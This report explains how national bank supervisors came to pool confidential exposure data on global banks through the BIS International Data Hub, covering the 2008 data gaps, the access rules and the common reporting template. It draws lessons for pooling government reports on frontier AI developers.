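# How supervisors pool confidential data on global banks, and what this shows for monitoring AI developers

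## Why bank supervisors began to pool their data

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can have its headquarters in one country and customers in most others. If these companies report only to their home governments, each government sees only the companies based in its own country. Governments could collect reports at home and pool the results, though how well that would work is an open question. Banking offers a precedent. Since 2013, national supervisors have passed confidential data reported by the largest international banks to the International Data Hub (the hub), a unit of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. The hub sends back reports on the whole group of banks.

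### The banks and the bodies that oversee them

A large international bank is a parent company with branches and subsidiaries in many countries. The home supervisor, normally an authority in the parent's country, oversees the whole group. A host supervisor oversees the part of a foreign group that operates in the supervisor's own country, such as the London subsidiary of a Japanese bank. To judge the group as a whole, a home supervisor needs consolidated data, which combine the figures for the parent and all its branches and subsidiaries worldwide.

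Three international bodies based in Basel recur in this history. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) belongs to central banks, and its general manager describes its mission in the BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) as helping them pursue monetary and financial stability. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for bank regulation, which its members put into national rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to monitor the financial system as a whole. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum in April 2009. The Forum began in 1999, after crises in Asia, Russia and Brazil had persuaded governments that these authorities needed to talk and act together more, as the FSB's Ben Cohen recalled in a 2009 interview with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

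The Basel Committee and the FSB decide which banks count as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), those whose failure could damage the world financial system. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, a 2017 conference paper by Tissot and Bese Goksu, staff of the BIS and the IMF, lists the five criteria: size, interconnectedness, how easily other firms could take over the bank's services, global activity and complexity. Banks supply the figures, national authorities validate them, and the Basel Committee then calculates the scores (Basel Committee, 2025). The FSB publishes the resulting list. It named the first G-SIBs in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The newest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, five of them Chinese, according to *FSB Keeps China’s Five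 Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) by the financial news service Yicai Global. Banks on the list must hold more capital than others. Whether they also report to the hub depends on their home states.

### What no supervisor could add up in 2008

In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. Large banks in many countries had contracts with both firms, which made Lehman and AIG their counterparties. A bank's exposure to a counterparty is the amount it could lose if the counterparty does not pay. No authority knew the banks' total exposure to Lehman or AIG, so none could tell how much damage the failure of either would do.

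Michael Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, described the scramble that followed. Hsu was by then acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of one of the main US bank supervisors. He recalled that in 2008 members of the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of senior officials from the agencies that oversee the largest financial firms, were trying to identify which counterparties their banks had in common and how much was at stake. Each supervisor knew its own banks' exposures, but none knew the combined exposures of all the banks.

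Hsu's account probably overstates slightly how much national supervisors knew. Many firms discovered during the crisis that they could not add up their own exposures quickly or with confidence, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014). Adding them up is hard because a big bank trades through many legal entities, and some of the companies it trades with may share an owner. If a bank could not say how much it would lose if AIG failed, its supervisor could hardly know either. Pooling data across borders closes the gap in information between countries, but not the gap inside the banks.

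The second gap arose from how supervision was organised. National regulators typically collected information on their own banks' large exposures, according to a footnote in the FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), but they lacked a consistent view of the links across borders and among the global banks themselves. The BIS had long compiled figures on total lending by one country's banks to borrowers in another, but Tissot and Bese Goksu point out that authorities did not share these data at the level of individual banks. An official could look up French banks' total claims on the United States, but the figures arrived late and did not show whether three of those banks were relying on the same American insurer.

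The authorities had also missed risks that banks had in common. The FSB described how large banks had collectively built up holdings of complex, hard-to-value securities and paid for them with short-term borrowing, which lenders could withdraw at once. Each bank's position might have seemed manageable, but it was dangerous for so many banks to hold the same one, because they would all try to sell at the same moment. Authorities also lacked good information on who was lending to the banks, such as which banks relied on money market funds, which tend to pull out quickly under stress.

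It is hard to establish how much harm the lack of data did. The FSB called it "very costly", but conceded in the same document that nobody can know whether policy would have been different with better data. The IMF and FSB's *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009) says that a lack of statistics did not cause the crisis, but left officials unprepared for events in areas that existing sources covered poorly. Both bodies were arguing for collecting more data, so they may have overstated the harm. It seems fairly safe to make the narrower claim that authorities could not act together in time because none of them could see how the big institutions were connected.

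### A table of banks and bond insurers

Some American officials had already found a way to see part of the picture. Hsu, who worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the mid-2000s, told the story at the hub's tenth anniversary. A certain trade had become very popular among the large dealer banks. A bank bought securities built from pools of other debts and rated AAA, the top credit rating. In Hsu's illustration, they yielded 25 basis points (0.25 percent). The bank then paid 15 basis points to protect them with a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller promises to cover the loss if a debt defaults. The remaining 10 basis points looked like risk-free profit. That came to $10 million a year on a $10 billion position, so banks had an incentive to do the trade on a very large scale.

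The main sellers of protection were specialist bond insurers such as Ambac, FGIC and MBIA, which were rated AAA at the time. The trade mostly did not appear in the risk reports that went to banks' senior managers. Because the protection offset the securities, banks calculated the net market risk as zero. A bank would lose money only if the securities and the insurer both failed, and the models treated that as too unlikely to matter. But the two failures were connected. An insurer that had sold the same protection to many banks would face all their claims together, in the same conditions that had made the securities fail.

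Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and examiners at the SEC came across the trade at about the same time. Hsu remembered that Tim Clark of the New York Fed had heard the SEC was looking at the bond insurers and called to suggest they compare notes. The two staffs built a simple table with a row for each bank or investment bank and a column for each bond insurer. Each cell showed the total face value of the protection that the bank had bought from the insurer. Hsu called the row and column totals "eye-opening".

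Hsu gave no figures, and he was speaking from memory at a celebration, about work he had taken part in. He was also cautious about the table's place in history, calling it an unofficial precursor and saying only that, to his knowledge, nobody had compiled derivatives exposures in this way before. Face value is also a crude measure, since it overstates a bank's loss if the securities keep some of their worth or the insurer has put up collateral. But the reason such a table is useful doesn't depend on the details of Hsu's recollection, as a small invented example shows.

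Suppose that three banks from three different countries have bought protection from two insurers, X and Y. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Claims on insurer X | Claims on insurer Y | Row total | Bank's own capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 18 | 7 | 25 | 100 |
| Bank B | 16 | 9 | 25 | 90 |
| Bank C | 20 | 4 | 24 | 110 |
| **Column total** | **54** | **20** | **74** | |
| Insurer's means to pay | 25 | 40 | | |

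The home supervisor of Bank A can see the first row. Its bank could claim at most 18 from X, which is less than a fifth of the bank's capital. If the supervisor also learns that X has 25 to pay claims with, it will be reassured, because 25 is more than 18. The supervisors of B and C can make the same comparison and be reassured too, and each will have read its own row correctly.

The column for X adds up to 54, so the three banks could together claim 54 from a company that has 25. If all the claims fell due, X would pay about 46 cents on the dollar and leave 29 unpaid. If the banks shared that loss in proportion to their claims, each would lose just under a tenth of its capital, all at the same time. Insurer Y has 40 to meet claims of 20, so it could pay everyone in full.

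Bank A's supervisor could not have found the total of 54 alone, because two of the three amounts in it were in other countries' confidential files. Combining the files gives a meaningful total only if the three banks measure their claims in the same way and on the same date, and treat X as a single company even if they deal with different subsidiaries of it.

The main argument for pooling is that some risks show up only when data on banks from several countries are combined, and a national supervisor sees only the data on its own banks. This suggests asking, before applying the idea to AI developers, which facts about them, if any, can be found only by comparing several companies' reports.

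### From an emergency list to a permanent hub

The Senior Supervisors Group turned the idea into a regular exercise within months of Lehman's failure. Its "Top 20" project began in late 2008 among agencies from the United States, Canada, Japan and seven European countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to Hsu, the group took the bond-insurer template and extended it from American firms to the major global banks. The group said the project was meant to give supervisors confidential information on how far the large firms were exposed to each other and to the same outsiders. It was also meant to test whether the firms could produce such figures accurately and on time, and the results of that test were disappointing.

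Each firm initially reported daily on its twenty largest exposures to each of three types of counterparty: banks, other financial institutions and companies outside finance. The measure of exposure was broader than the one in the bond-insurer table. It covered derivatives, ordinary loans, short-term deposits with other institutions, lending against securities and holdings of a counterparty's own securities, and it subtracted collateral and hedges. The New York Fed compiled the returns for the group. Supervisors at first wanted the figures within two business days. In April 2011 they accepted weekly reports within three business days, provided that firms could return to daily reporting in a crisis. Nineteen firms were taking part by 2012.

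Because the lists covered only each bank's largest exposures, a counterparty that ranked twenty-first at every bank would appear on none of them, however much it owed the banks in total. The advantage of the format was that supervisors could start quickly. They didn't need to create a new body, because the forum already existed and one of its members was willing to compile the data.

Meanwhile, in April 2009, a working group of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, asked the IMF and the FSB to identify the gaps in information that the crisis had revealed. Their report of October 2009 made twenty recommendations, which G20 finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the next month at St Andrews in Scotland, as the IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the High-Level Conference* records. Two of them led to the hub. Under Recommendation 8, the FSB was to look into better ways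 to collect and share information on the links between individual institutions. Under Recommendation 9, it was to draft, by the end of 2010, a common template showing how exposed each of the most important institutions was to different financial sectors and national markets.

The IMF and FSB based their case for the pair on the needs of national authorities as much as on global ones. A country has to know how its own banks and markets connect to the few institutions that can spread losses everywhere. It also needs to know about foreign institutions with offices on its soil, but supervisory colleges, the standing groups in which the home and host supervisors of one bank exchange information, did not include every host. If all home authorities used the same template, their figures could be compared and added up, and the report suggested that an international body might be best suited to do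 the adding. It also warned that some supervisors faced legal limits on what they could share, and that success would require high-level support, particularly in the countries that were home to most of the institutions concerned.

In October 1998 a larger group of countries, the G22, had already recommended a working party on how to compile and publish data on the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and other big investors. The IMF and the FSB noted in 2009 that nobody had followed up on the recommendation.

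This time the work went ahead, though more slowly than the G20 had asked. The FSB set up a working group in 2010 under Aerdt Houben of the Dutch central bank. In October 2011, nine months after the deadline for a draft template, the group was still consulting banks and others on what the FSB called preliminary proposals, with several questions left open. The consultation also raised the possibility of storing the data each country collected in a central hub at the BIS. Collection and pooling began in March 2013, and the FSB (2013) announced this on 18 April. The participating authorities formed what is now the Hub Governance Group, made up of senior officials who oversee how the data are collected and shared. The authorities also agreed that the hub's reports would go only to supervisors inside the arrangement.

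Both kinds of data that the hub collected in 2013 largely existed already. The institution-to-institution data, a bank's positions with named counterparties, came from the Top 20 project, which moved to Basel and grew into a "Top 50". The institution-to-aggregate data, a bank's positions with whole countries, sectors, currencies or markets, at first came from individual banks' returns. Central banks had for years added these returns up into national totals for the BIS statistics, which had been too coarse to help in 2008. Home authorities now passed on the largest banks' returns one by one. Data on the banks' sources of funding and their full balance sheets followed in later phases.

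Tissot and Bese Goksu put political support first among the lessons of the exercise, saying that the G20's explicit request had provided the push to organise the sharing. But supervisors had already been exchanging exposure data for about a year when the ministers met at St Andrews, so the G20 mandate seems to have made the exchange permanent and widened its scope. The 1998 proposal came from a high-level group but had no working exercise behind it, and it lapsed. Two cases cannot settle the point, but they suggest that a small group with an urgent need of its own can start such a scheme but needs governments to make it last.

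### How large the hub is

According to Hsu, 25 G-SIBs were supplying data by October 2023, more than 80 percent of all G-SIBs. Five banks that matter mainly to their domestic financial systems also supplied data, and the 30 banks came from 11 jurisdictions. Hsu counted every bank that contributed to "one or more" of the hub's datasets, so fewer may have contributed to all of them. This appears to be the latest public count. The BIS describes the reporting banks on its website only as a set of large global financial institutions, and the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022) refers to "a large number of G-SIBs" without giving a figure.

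Tissot and Bese Goksu explained in 2017 that a number of the missing G-SIBs fell outside the exercise because their home jurisdictions did not take part. States decide whether to join, and when one does not, all its banks are left out, so a bank's absence does not necessarily mean that it refused.

If Bank C's home state did not take part, the invented table would show total claims on insurer X of 34 instead of 54, and a shortfall of 9 instead of 29. The pool would still contain some data on Bank C, because reporting banks must list it as a counterparty if it is among their largest. Supervisors could then see part of what Bank C owed to others, but not what others owed to Bank C, which is where its own losses would come from.

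## Agreeing who may see the data

The supervisors who began pooling data in 2013 were sharing information that, if leaked, could set off the sort of crisis they hoped the pool would help them prevent. In the invented table, Bank C could survive the failure of insurer X. But if Bank C's lenders saw the size of its claim on X before anyone had worked out the likely loss, they might all withdraw their money, which could bring the bank down.

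Secrecy laws were the other obstacle. A supervisor can compel a bank to hand over figures that the bank would show nobody else, but must keep them secret. The FSB noted in 2011 that national rules often strictly protected everything a supervisor collected, including some figures that banks routinely published in their accounts.

Sharing bank data was hard even within a single country. In 2012 the Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, surveyed its members. According to the IFC's *Data-sharing* (2015), many central banks found sharing bank data a real challenge because of legal limits, a general reluctance to share confidential data and the extra work. The committee warned against sharing without a clear legal basis, because some authorities then end up knowing more than others, which can be disastrous in a crisis. A parliament can change the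 law in its own country but not in all the countries that wanted to pool data on G-SIBs, so their supervisors had to write an agreement that fitted each country's laws.

### The principles of 2011

By the time the FSB consulted on the common data template in October 2011, a group of data users and legal experts had started work on the rules of access. They had to reconcile three aims: collecting the right data, giving every authority the data its duties required, and protecting sensitive data while respecting each country's laws. The FSB drew up eight principles to guide them.

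Five of the principles limit who can see the data and what they can do with them. Data that are sensitive for supervisors, companies or markets must have the highest protection. Staff who see them must be bound by law or contract to follow strict guidelines on confidentiality and use. An authority's access depends on its mandate, meaning the tasks it has to carry out, and should be in proportion to it. There must be systems to detect breaches of confidentiality, and severe penalties for any breach. Everyone must respect national laws and international agreements on sharing information, though the FSB added that some countries might have to change their laws.

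The other three principles support openness. National authorities and international agencies should have the information they need to do their work effectively. Access should be efficient, within the agreed safeguards. The public should get more standardised, non-confidential data on large financial institutions.

Access in proportion to mandate is hard to apply. The supervisor of Bank A has to judge whether its bank has bought too much protection from insurer X, so it has good reason to ask which other banks have claims on X and how large those claims are. An international body that watches the whole financial system might manage with the total of 54, or it might argue that it cannot do its job without knowing which banks would suffer. The principle does not settle such an argument, so access depends largely on who decides what a mandate requires.

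The FSB also treated the two main kinds of data differently. It assumed that institution-to-institution data, such as Bank A's claim on insurer X, were commercially sensitive. It was more relaxed about institution-to-aggregate data, such as Bank A's total lending to Brazilian companies, and argued that publishing more of them would help markets work. A small group was to recommend which figures from the template to publish. The hub's own data have stayed secret, and the BIS now states that they "cannot be made available" to anyone outside the agencies and institutions in the arrangement.

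### The multilateral framework

The participating authorities put the principles into practice through a memorandum of understanding called the Multilateral Framework. Such a memorandum is a written agreement on cooperation between authorities, and it usually has no legal force.

This makes the principle on penalties hard to honour. A non-binding agreement cannot impose a fine on an official who leaks a bank's figures; only the law of the official's own country can. This is probably why the participating jurisdictions assessed each other's confidentiality regimes before joining the framework, a step that Tissot and Bese Goksu describe. The supervisor of Bank A could then let the supervisor of Bank B see Bank A's figures, knowing what penalties an official in Bank B's country would face for leaking them.

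At each home supervisor, only designated staff may read the hub's reports. The institutions that receive data have also set up strict internal controls covering their procedures and computer systems.

The Hub Governance Group oversees all this, and its only members are supervisors from the jurisdictions that supply data. Philippe Billard chaired it in October 2023, according to Hsu, and a separate Technical Analysis Group oversaw the quality of the data and analysis. The national authorities also became responsible for maintaining the template and guiding the banks that fill it in, as the FSB had announced in 2013. The BIS runs the hub day to day, but the authorities that supply the data still decide who sees them.

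The banks also worried about leaks. Four trade associations, which said they covered nearly all the G-SIBs, answered the FSB's consultation in November 2011. They supported a common template in principle, but fuller support depended on several conditions, including a clear answer to their concerns about data security. According to Mondo Visione's *Joint Trade Associations Comment On The Consultative Document On Data Template* (2011), they asked for protocols, firewalls and legal protections. They also wanted a small group of supervisors to do the main work of interpreting the data, and proposed an expert group with a representative from each G-SIB's home supervisor.

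The banks got most of what they asked for. Named data go only to a small circle of supervisors, the Hub Governance Group resembles the committee the associations had proposed, and the mutual assessments partly met the request for legal protection. But the letter deserves only some of the credit, because supervisors had been exchanging the Top 20 lists within a small circle since late 2008 and had their own reasons to keep it small.

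The framework gives less protection to companies that do not report to the hub. A bank's list of its largest counterparties may name an insurer, an investment fund or a manufacturer, and Tissot and Bese Goksu point out that the authorities in the arrangement do not supervise all of these companies. A listed company may therefore have nobody in the Governance Group to look after its interests, whereas a reporting bank has its home supervisor.

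Disclosure rules also differ between countries. In 2017 much of the institution-to-aggregate data was already public in the United States, while other jurisdictions had stricter rules. A report that combines American figures with those of other members presumably has to satisfy the strictest member's rules.

Tissot and Bese Goksu drew two practical lessons from the negotiations. First, members should agree in advance exactly what they mean by "data sharing", since the phrase can cover anything from a copy of a bank's full return to a single total. Second, because sharing depends on trust, each step has to succeed before members decide on the next. The hub had an advantage in building trust because many of its first members had already exchanged exposure data for more than four years.

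### Which countries belong

Hsu did not name the 11 jurisdictions he counted in October 2023, but he thanked reporting teams at banks in North America, Europe and Asia. The BIS does not list the jurisdictions on its page about the hub. The hub took over the Top 20 project, which had agencies from ten countries, so if all ten stayed, they would account for ten of the 11. Germany is very likely a member, because the IMF and FSB reported in 2022 that German authorities used the data on systemically important institutions to watch for risks in the banking sector.

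China probably does not take part. Hsu described 25 G-SIBs as more than 80 percent of the total, so the total was at most 31 and no more than six were missing. Four Chinese banks were on the FSB's list when Hsu spoke, and their absence would explain most of the gap. A fifth, Bank of Communications, was added in November 2023. China also had no part in the Top 20 project. This evidence is circumstantial, and China could have joined since 2023. The IMF and FSB wrote that data on full balance sheets had begun to arrive from "all relevant jurisdictions", but they did not say which ones were relevant.

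If China is outside, members can still learn something about its big banks when they are counterparties of the reporting banks, but Chinese supervisors get no data in return. This gives China a reason to join. However, a new member has to reveal whom its banks have lent to and who funds them, and let foreign authorities examine its secrecy rules.

### Who sees what

The original plan was to give more institutions access to the data in three phases. Rahmouni-Rousseau (2014) presented it at a conference in Basel on behalf of the FSB's secretariat, in *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy*. Home supervisors would see both kinds of data from the start, and the central banks of the same countries would see both in the second phase. In the third, the BIS, the FSB and the IMF would see only institution-to-aggregate data. The rule the BIS gives today is narrower.

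| Reader | Plan in 2014 | Rule on the BIS page today |
|---|---|---|
| Home supervisors of reporting banks | Both kinds of data from phase 1 | Confidential reports for designated staff |
| Central banks of the same countries | Both kinds of data from phase 2 | No separate mention |
| BIS, FSB and IMF | Institution-to-aggregate data from phase 3 | Special reports from time to time for "selected" institutions, at aggregate level, if all the home authorities approve |
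| Supervisors in other countries | No mention | No access |

Many central banks also supervise banks, which qualifies them for the reports. A central bank that does not supervise banks seems to have no access, unless the members have made an arrangement that the BIS does not mention.

Hsu's speech and the BIS rule both say that international institutions get combined figures, but they seem to differ on how regularly. Hsu said in 2023 that the BIS, the IMF and the FSB received "aggregated monitoring reports", which sounds like a regular service, though he did not say how often the reports went out. The BIS describes special reports from time to time. Tissot and Bese Goksu, who also said that the institutions get combined figures, described two channels in 2017: reports tailored to the institutions, and ad hoc information to support particular pieces of policy work. Most likely, Hsu had the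 tailored reports in mind, while the BIS page describes the ad hoc ones or treats both as special reports. The members may also have tightened the rule since 2023.

Hsu's list places the BIS among the outsiders, even though the hub is one of its own units. This implies a firewall inside the BIS, with the hub's staff working with data on single banks while other BIS economists get the same kind of combined report as the IMF. A host that is also a potential user of the data has to build firewalls of this kind.

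Every home authority has to agree before a special report goes out, so any one of them can block it. A supervisor whose bank is in trouble has the strongest motive to refuse, and may refuse just when the IMF most wants the information. Whether a member has ever done so is not public. The rule does let a supervisor join the hub without fearing that a majority will later vote to pass on its banks' data.

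### How the IMF came to see only totals

The 2011 principles held that international agencies should have the information they needed. Eighteen months later, the FSB announced that the hub's reports would go only to national supervisors in the network. The 2014 plan included the IMF in the last phase. By 2017, when the hub had been running for four years, the Governance Group had agreed to send international institutions some information, but Tissot of the BIS and Bese Goksu of the IMF wrote that the practical details were still under discussion.

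During these years the G20 was pressing countries to share more data of all kinds. The IMF and FSB's *Sixth Progress Report on the Implementation of the G-20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2015) lists confidentiality constraints among the difficulties countries faced. In the initiative's second phase, the G20 then encouraged countries to make detailed data more accessible, "if needed by revisiting existing confidentiality constraints" (quoted in the IFC's *Guidance Note 3*, 2023).

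In early 2017 almost 90 people from governments and international organisations met in Frankfurt to discuss barriers to sharing data. According to the Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics' *Update on the Data Gaps Initiative and the Outcome of the Workshop* (2017), they agreed that the law caused only some of the restrictions, and that others had technical, financial or cultural causes. Some authorities treated data as confidential even when anyone could find them on the web. The workshop urged countries to share as much as they could on a "need to know" basis. It also raised the idea of a "global aggregator", a body that would receive data on individual firms from many countries, combine them and pass on only the results. The hub already came close to this role in its dealings with the IMF.

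The pressure seems to have had little effect on access to data on G-SIBs. In their closing report in 2022, the IMF and FSB wrote that the information was available to limited groups of users as needed. None of these documents records an open dispute over the IMF's access, though the IMF would be unlikely to air one in a joint report with the FSB. The documents show a slow negotiation in which the authorities that supplied the data conceded very little.

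### What the small circle buys and what it costs

Under this design, nearly everyone who can see named data also supplies some. A supervisor that let another country's figures leak would risk losing access to the pool, and would give other members a reason to be careless with its own banks' figures. These risks probably do more to keep the data safe than the memorandum does. The IMF and the FSB have no banks to report on, so they cannot offer the same assurance.

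The drawback is that the IMF cannot see individual banks, and totals can hide how much of the risk falls on any one of them. Suppose three banks, each with capital of 100, have lent a total of 90 to a country that then repays nothing. If each bank lent 30, all three lose a lot but survive. If one bank lent the whole 90, it loses nine tenths of its capital and may well fail. The IMF would see the same total in both cases.

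A total can also reveal an individual bank's figure. If only two banks contribute, anyone who knows one bank's figure can find the other by subtraction. Statisticians therefore often require at least three contributors, a rule that the Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics mentions. Hsu's 30 banks came from 11 jurisdictions, an average of fewer than three each, so at least one jurisdiction had fewer than three. If the hub applies such a rule, it has to combine some home countries' totals before giving them to the IMF, which makes the figures even vaguer.

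The restrictions limit what policymakers can do with the data. Rahmouni-Rousseau listed uses the FSB had in mind, such as measuring how closely the G-SIBs were connected to each other and finding other banks with close ties to them. These tasks need data on named institutions, which the FSB itself would not receive even in the final phase. She suggested three ways round the problem: combining figures, removing names, and giving the hub more capacity for its own analysis. The last looks the most promising. The FSB could put a question to the hub, whose staff would analyse the named data and send back only the answer. Removing names may not hide a very large bank's identity, because a reader who knows the industry may recognise it from its figures alone. The IFC regarded anonymisation as a fallback, partly because of its cost.

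Rahmouni-Rousseau added that how much the data are used was becoming more important in weighing the costs and benefits of collecting them. Banks and supervisors pay the full cost of producing the data even if few people read the results.

Host countries without a reporting bank of their own lose the most. In a small country whose largest bank is a subsidiary of Bank B, the host supervisor can inspect the subsidiary's books, but they don't show that the whole group has a claim of 16 on insurer X. The supervisor may learn this in the supervisory college for Bank B, if it has a seat there. Even then, it would not learn that three banks together have claims of 54 on X, which can pay 25, although X's failure could do great damage to the country's economy.

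Under the 2011 principle, that supervisor has a strong claim to the data, since protecting its own banking system is plainly part of its mandate. In 2009 the IMF and the FSB had cited the needs of such countries to argue for a common template. In practice, access has depended more on what a country contributes than on what it needs. If governments pooled reports on frontier AI developers under the same rule, only those with such a developer at home would see the results. Countries that only used the developers' systems would be in the same position as the small host country.

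## Writing one return for all banks and combining the answers

The secrecy rules let supervisors pool their banks' figures, but to reach a total such as the 54 claimed from insurer X, they also needed the figures to be comparable. Wright (2011), in *IIF Comments on the FSB's Consultation Paper on Understanding Financial Linkages*, told the FSB that the industry had no single method of calculating an exposure, so one bank's figures were hard to compare with another's. Wright wrote for the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association whose members included every bank that might have to report.

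The FSB proposed a common data template, a single set of tables and definitions for all participating banks. Its consultation paper of October 2011 listed ten questions that the data should help answer. They included which banks had lent heavily to a particular country's government, whether large banks were together building up property loans in the same place, and which of them would suffer most from a run on money market funds.

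### Four kinds of data

The FSB sorted the data it wanted into four kinds. One kind, institution-to-institution data, covers named counterparties and lets supervisors trace how one firm's failure would hurt others. Another, institution-to-aggregate data, covers whole countries and sectors and can reveal dangers that lists of names would miss. If three banks have each lent to a different property developer in Spain, no developer appears on more than one bank's list, but a fall in Spanish property prices would hurt all three banks.

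Structural data describe the bank itself: its income, bad loans and capital, its subsidiaries, and its share of services such as payments, which customers would have to find elsewhere if it failed. A supervisor needs these data to judge whether a claim of 18 is large for the bank that holds it.

Banks would supply the remaining data only on request. The FSB would define some requests in advance, such as monthly figures in place of quarterly ones, and banks would answer at about five days' notice. Other requests could not be defined in advance, because nobody could foresee where the next crisis would start. The FSB suggested a six-step procedure for these, adapted from the European Central Bank. It began with a check that no authority already had the data and ended with a review of what had gone wrong.

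A list of each bank's top counterparties misses any firm that ranks just too low at every bank. Special requests could partly fill this gap, because authorities worried about insurer X could ask every bank for its claims on that company.

### The fifty largest counterparties

For the institution-to-institution data, the FSB proposed one table of the firms that owed each bank the most and another of the firms that supplied most of its funding.

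| | Largest exposures | Largest sources of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Firms named | 50 | 50 |
| Breakdown | 8 types: loans and credit lines, securities lending, repo, money market placements, debt and equity securities, credit hedges, derivatives, unsecured settlement lines | 5 types: wholesale deposits, securities lending and repo, asset-backed commercial paper, other commercial paper, other short-term funding. Each type split into 3 to 5 maturities |
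| Amounts | Principal, gross market value, collateral, net market value, potential future exposure | Principal |
| Frequency | Weekly or monthly | Weekly or monthly |
| Deadline | 3 days | 3 days |

Repo is short-term borrowing in which the borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back. Commercial paper is short-term debt that investors can trade. A bank that filled every cell of the exposure table would enter 2,000 figures.

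Both tables call for consolidated data. A bank might deal with the same insurer through a subsidiary in London and a branch in New York. National statistics usually count the business of firms resident in one country, so each country's figures would include only part of the bank's claim on the insurer. The FSB wanted the whole claim because the parent company bears its subsidiaries' losses and holds capital against them. Banks also had to report each counterparty as a single group.

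The FSB also wanted to know how much a bank would lose if a counterparty failed, which is often much less than the face value of their contracts. Suppose Bank A has two derivative contracts with Bank B, one worth 10 to Bank A and the other worth 4 to Bank B. If the law lets Bank A set one against the other, its claim is 6. The FSB called this amount "gross", although it is calculated after the set-off. If Bank A also holds collateral of 3 and has bought credit protection worth 1, its net exposure is 2. If Bank A had given Bank B more collateral than it needed to, it would add the excess to its exposure, since a failing Bank B might not return it.

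In the trade with the bond insurers, a net risk of zero had hidden the banks' dependence on the insurers. To avoid repeating this mistake, the template had columns for amounts before hedging as well as net amounts, and one for potential future exposure, an estimate of how large a claim could become if markets moved. A supervisor could then see how much of a bank's apparent safety depended on others paying what they had promised.

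### How detail multiplies

Size was a harder problem for the institution-to-aggregate tables, because the FSB wanted to split each bank's exposures by country, sector, instrument, currency and remaining maturity. It had not decided how finely to divide them, and it asked the banks what each option would cost.

The most detailed option had 30 countries, 12 sectors, 10 types of instrument (one of them a total), 7 currencies and 5 maturities. If a bank reports every combination, which statisticians call crossing, the number of cells is

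30 × 12 × 10 × 7 × 5 = 126,000.

Each cell would need four measures: principal, gross market value, collateral and net market value. Each bank would therefore report 504,000 figures every quarter. Many would be zero, but the bank's systems would have to be able to fill any of them. Even the coarsest version, with 7 sectors, 8 instruments and 3 maturities, has 35,280 cells per measure. Smaller financial centres would go in a further table.

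The FSB's alternative was to collect two smaller tables. One crosses country, sector and instrument (30 × 12 × 10 = 3,600 cells), and the other crosses instrument, currency and maturity (10 × 7 × 5 = 350 cells). Together they have 3,950 cells, about 3 percent of the number in the full table.

This saving leaves some questions without an answer. Suppose a bank has lent 10 to companies in Brazil and 10 to companies in Mexico, half of the total in dollars and half in local currencies. The country table shows 10 for Brazil and 10 for Mexico. The currency table shows 10 in dollars and 10 in other currencies. The two tables would look the same whether the Brazilian companies had borrowed only dollars or none at all. The difference matters if the Brazilian currency collapses, because a company that earns reais and owes dollars may then be unable to pay.

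One of the FSB's ten questions was how much dollar funding a given country's companies had received from G-SIBs and when they had to repay it. This could be answered from the full crossing but not from the two small tables.

### What the banks objected to

The FSB gave the industry about a month to reply. The trade associations supported the aim of better data but disliked much of the plan.

They objected most strongly to weekly reports with a three-day deadline. The British Bankers' Association told the FSB that banks then had 20 days to report large exposures, and it suggested starting with quarterly reports. The International Banking Federation wrote in its reply, *FSB Consultation on Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011), that a bank needs time to collect, combine and check figures from its subsidiaries. It also argued that the frequency should depend on how fast the figures change,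 and that monthly reports would be enough for a bank's largest exposures because these change slowly.

The complaint about the deadline was weaker than it sounded, because nineteen firms were already sending the Senior Supervisors Group weekly lists of up to 60 counterparties within three business days. The largest banks could evidently report some data that quickly. But the associations also represented banks that didn't send these lists, and the new tables required more detail and stricter definitions. The argument about the pace of change holds in calm periods but not in a panic, when exposures can change within days, so the FSB wanted the power to ask for more frequent reports under stress.

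The two sides made no progress on cost. The FSB asked banks to rate the cost of each option from 1 to 5. The British Bankers' Association left many of the questions unanswered, and Wright replied that nobody could estimate the cost of reporting items that the FSB had not yet defined. Banks also feared having to report similar figures twice, once under national rules and again under the template. Wright supported a common template on the assumption that it would replace national returns.

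They also worried about the open-ended requests. Wright pointed out that a bank cannot retrieve a figure its systems never recorded, and that changing large systems takes a long time. The International Banking Federation worried instead that home supervisors would do little more than pass data on to Basel. It wanted them to keep control of the data and the process, because they know the banks and can answer technical questions. The hub's eventual rules largely met that demand by having home supervisors collect the data and govern their use.

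Some of the disputes over definitions lasted for years. *Comments on the revised Phase 3 template* (Schraa, 2015), sent to the FSB on behalf of the IIF in June 2015, listed many unresolved points. These included whether a government pension fund counts as government or as a pension fund, and whether a German company's deposit at the London branch of a German bank is a domestic or a foreign position. The banks in Schraa's working group disagreed about how to treat branches.

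Guarantees caused a more serious problem. Schraa argued that a bank that has bought protection should name the seller, because the bank loses money if the seller cannot pay. When the bank has sold protection, the borrower whose default would trigger a payment matters more. But the FSB might want banks to name the other party to the contract in both cases, to see how the banks were connected, and Schraa could not tell which approach it intended. If Bank A had named the borrower and Bank B the insurer, the column total for insurer X would have been too low, even though each bank had followed a sensible rule.

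### What the supervisors changed

The FSB tested the detailed tables with the banks through a Quantitative Impact Analysis, and discussed a revised draft with them at a workshop in Basel in May 2015. Schraa welcomed the revisions but still called compliance "a massive task". By December the overall complexity had fallen, according to the IIF (2015), though the demands for data remained substantial.

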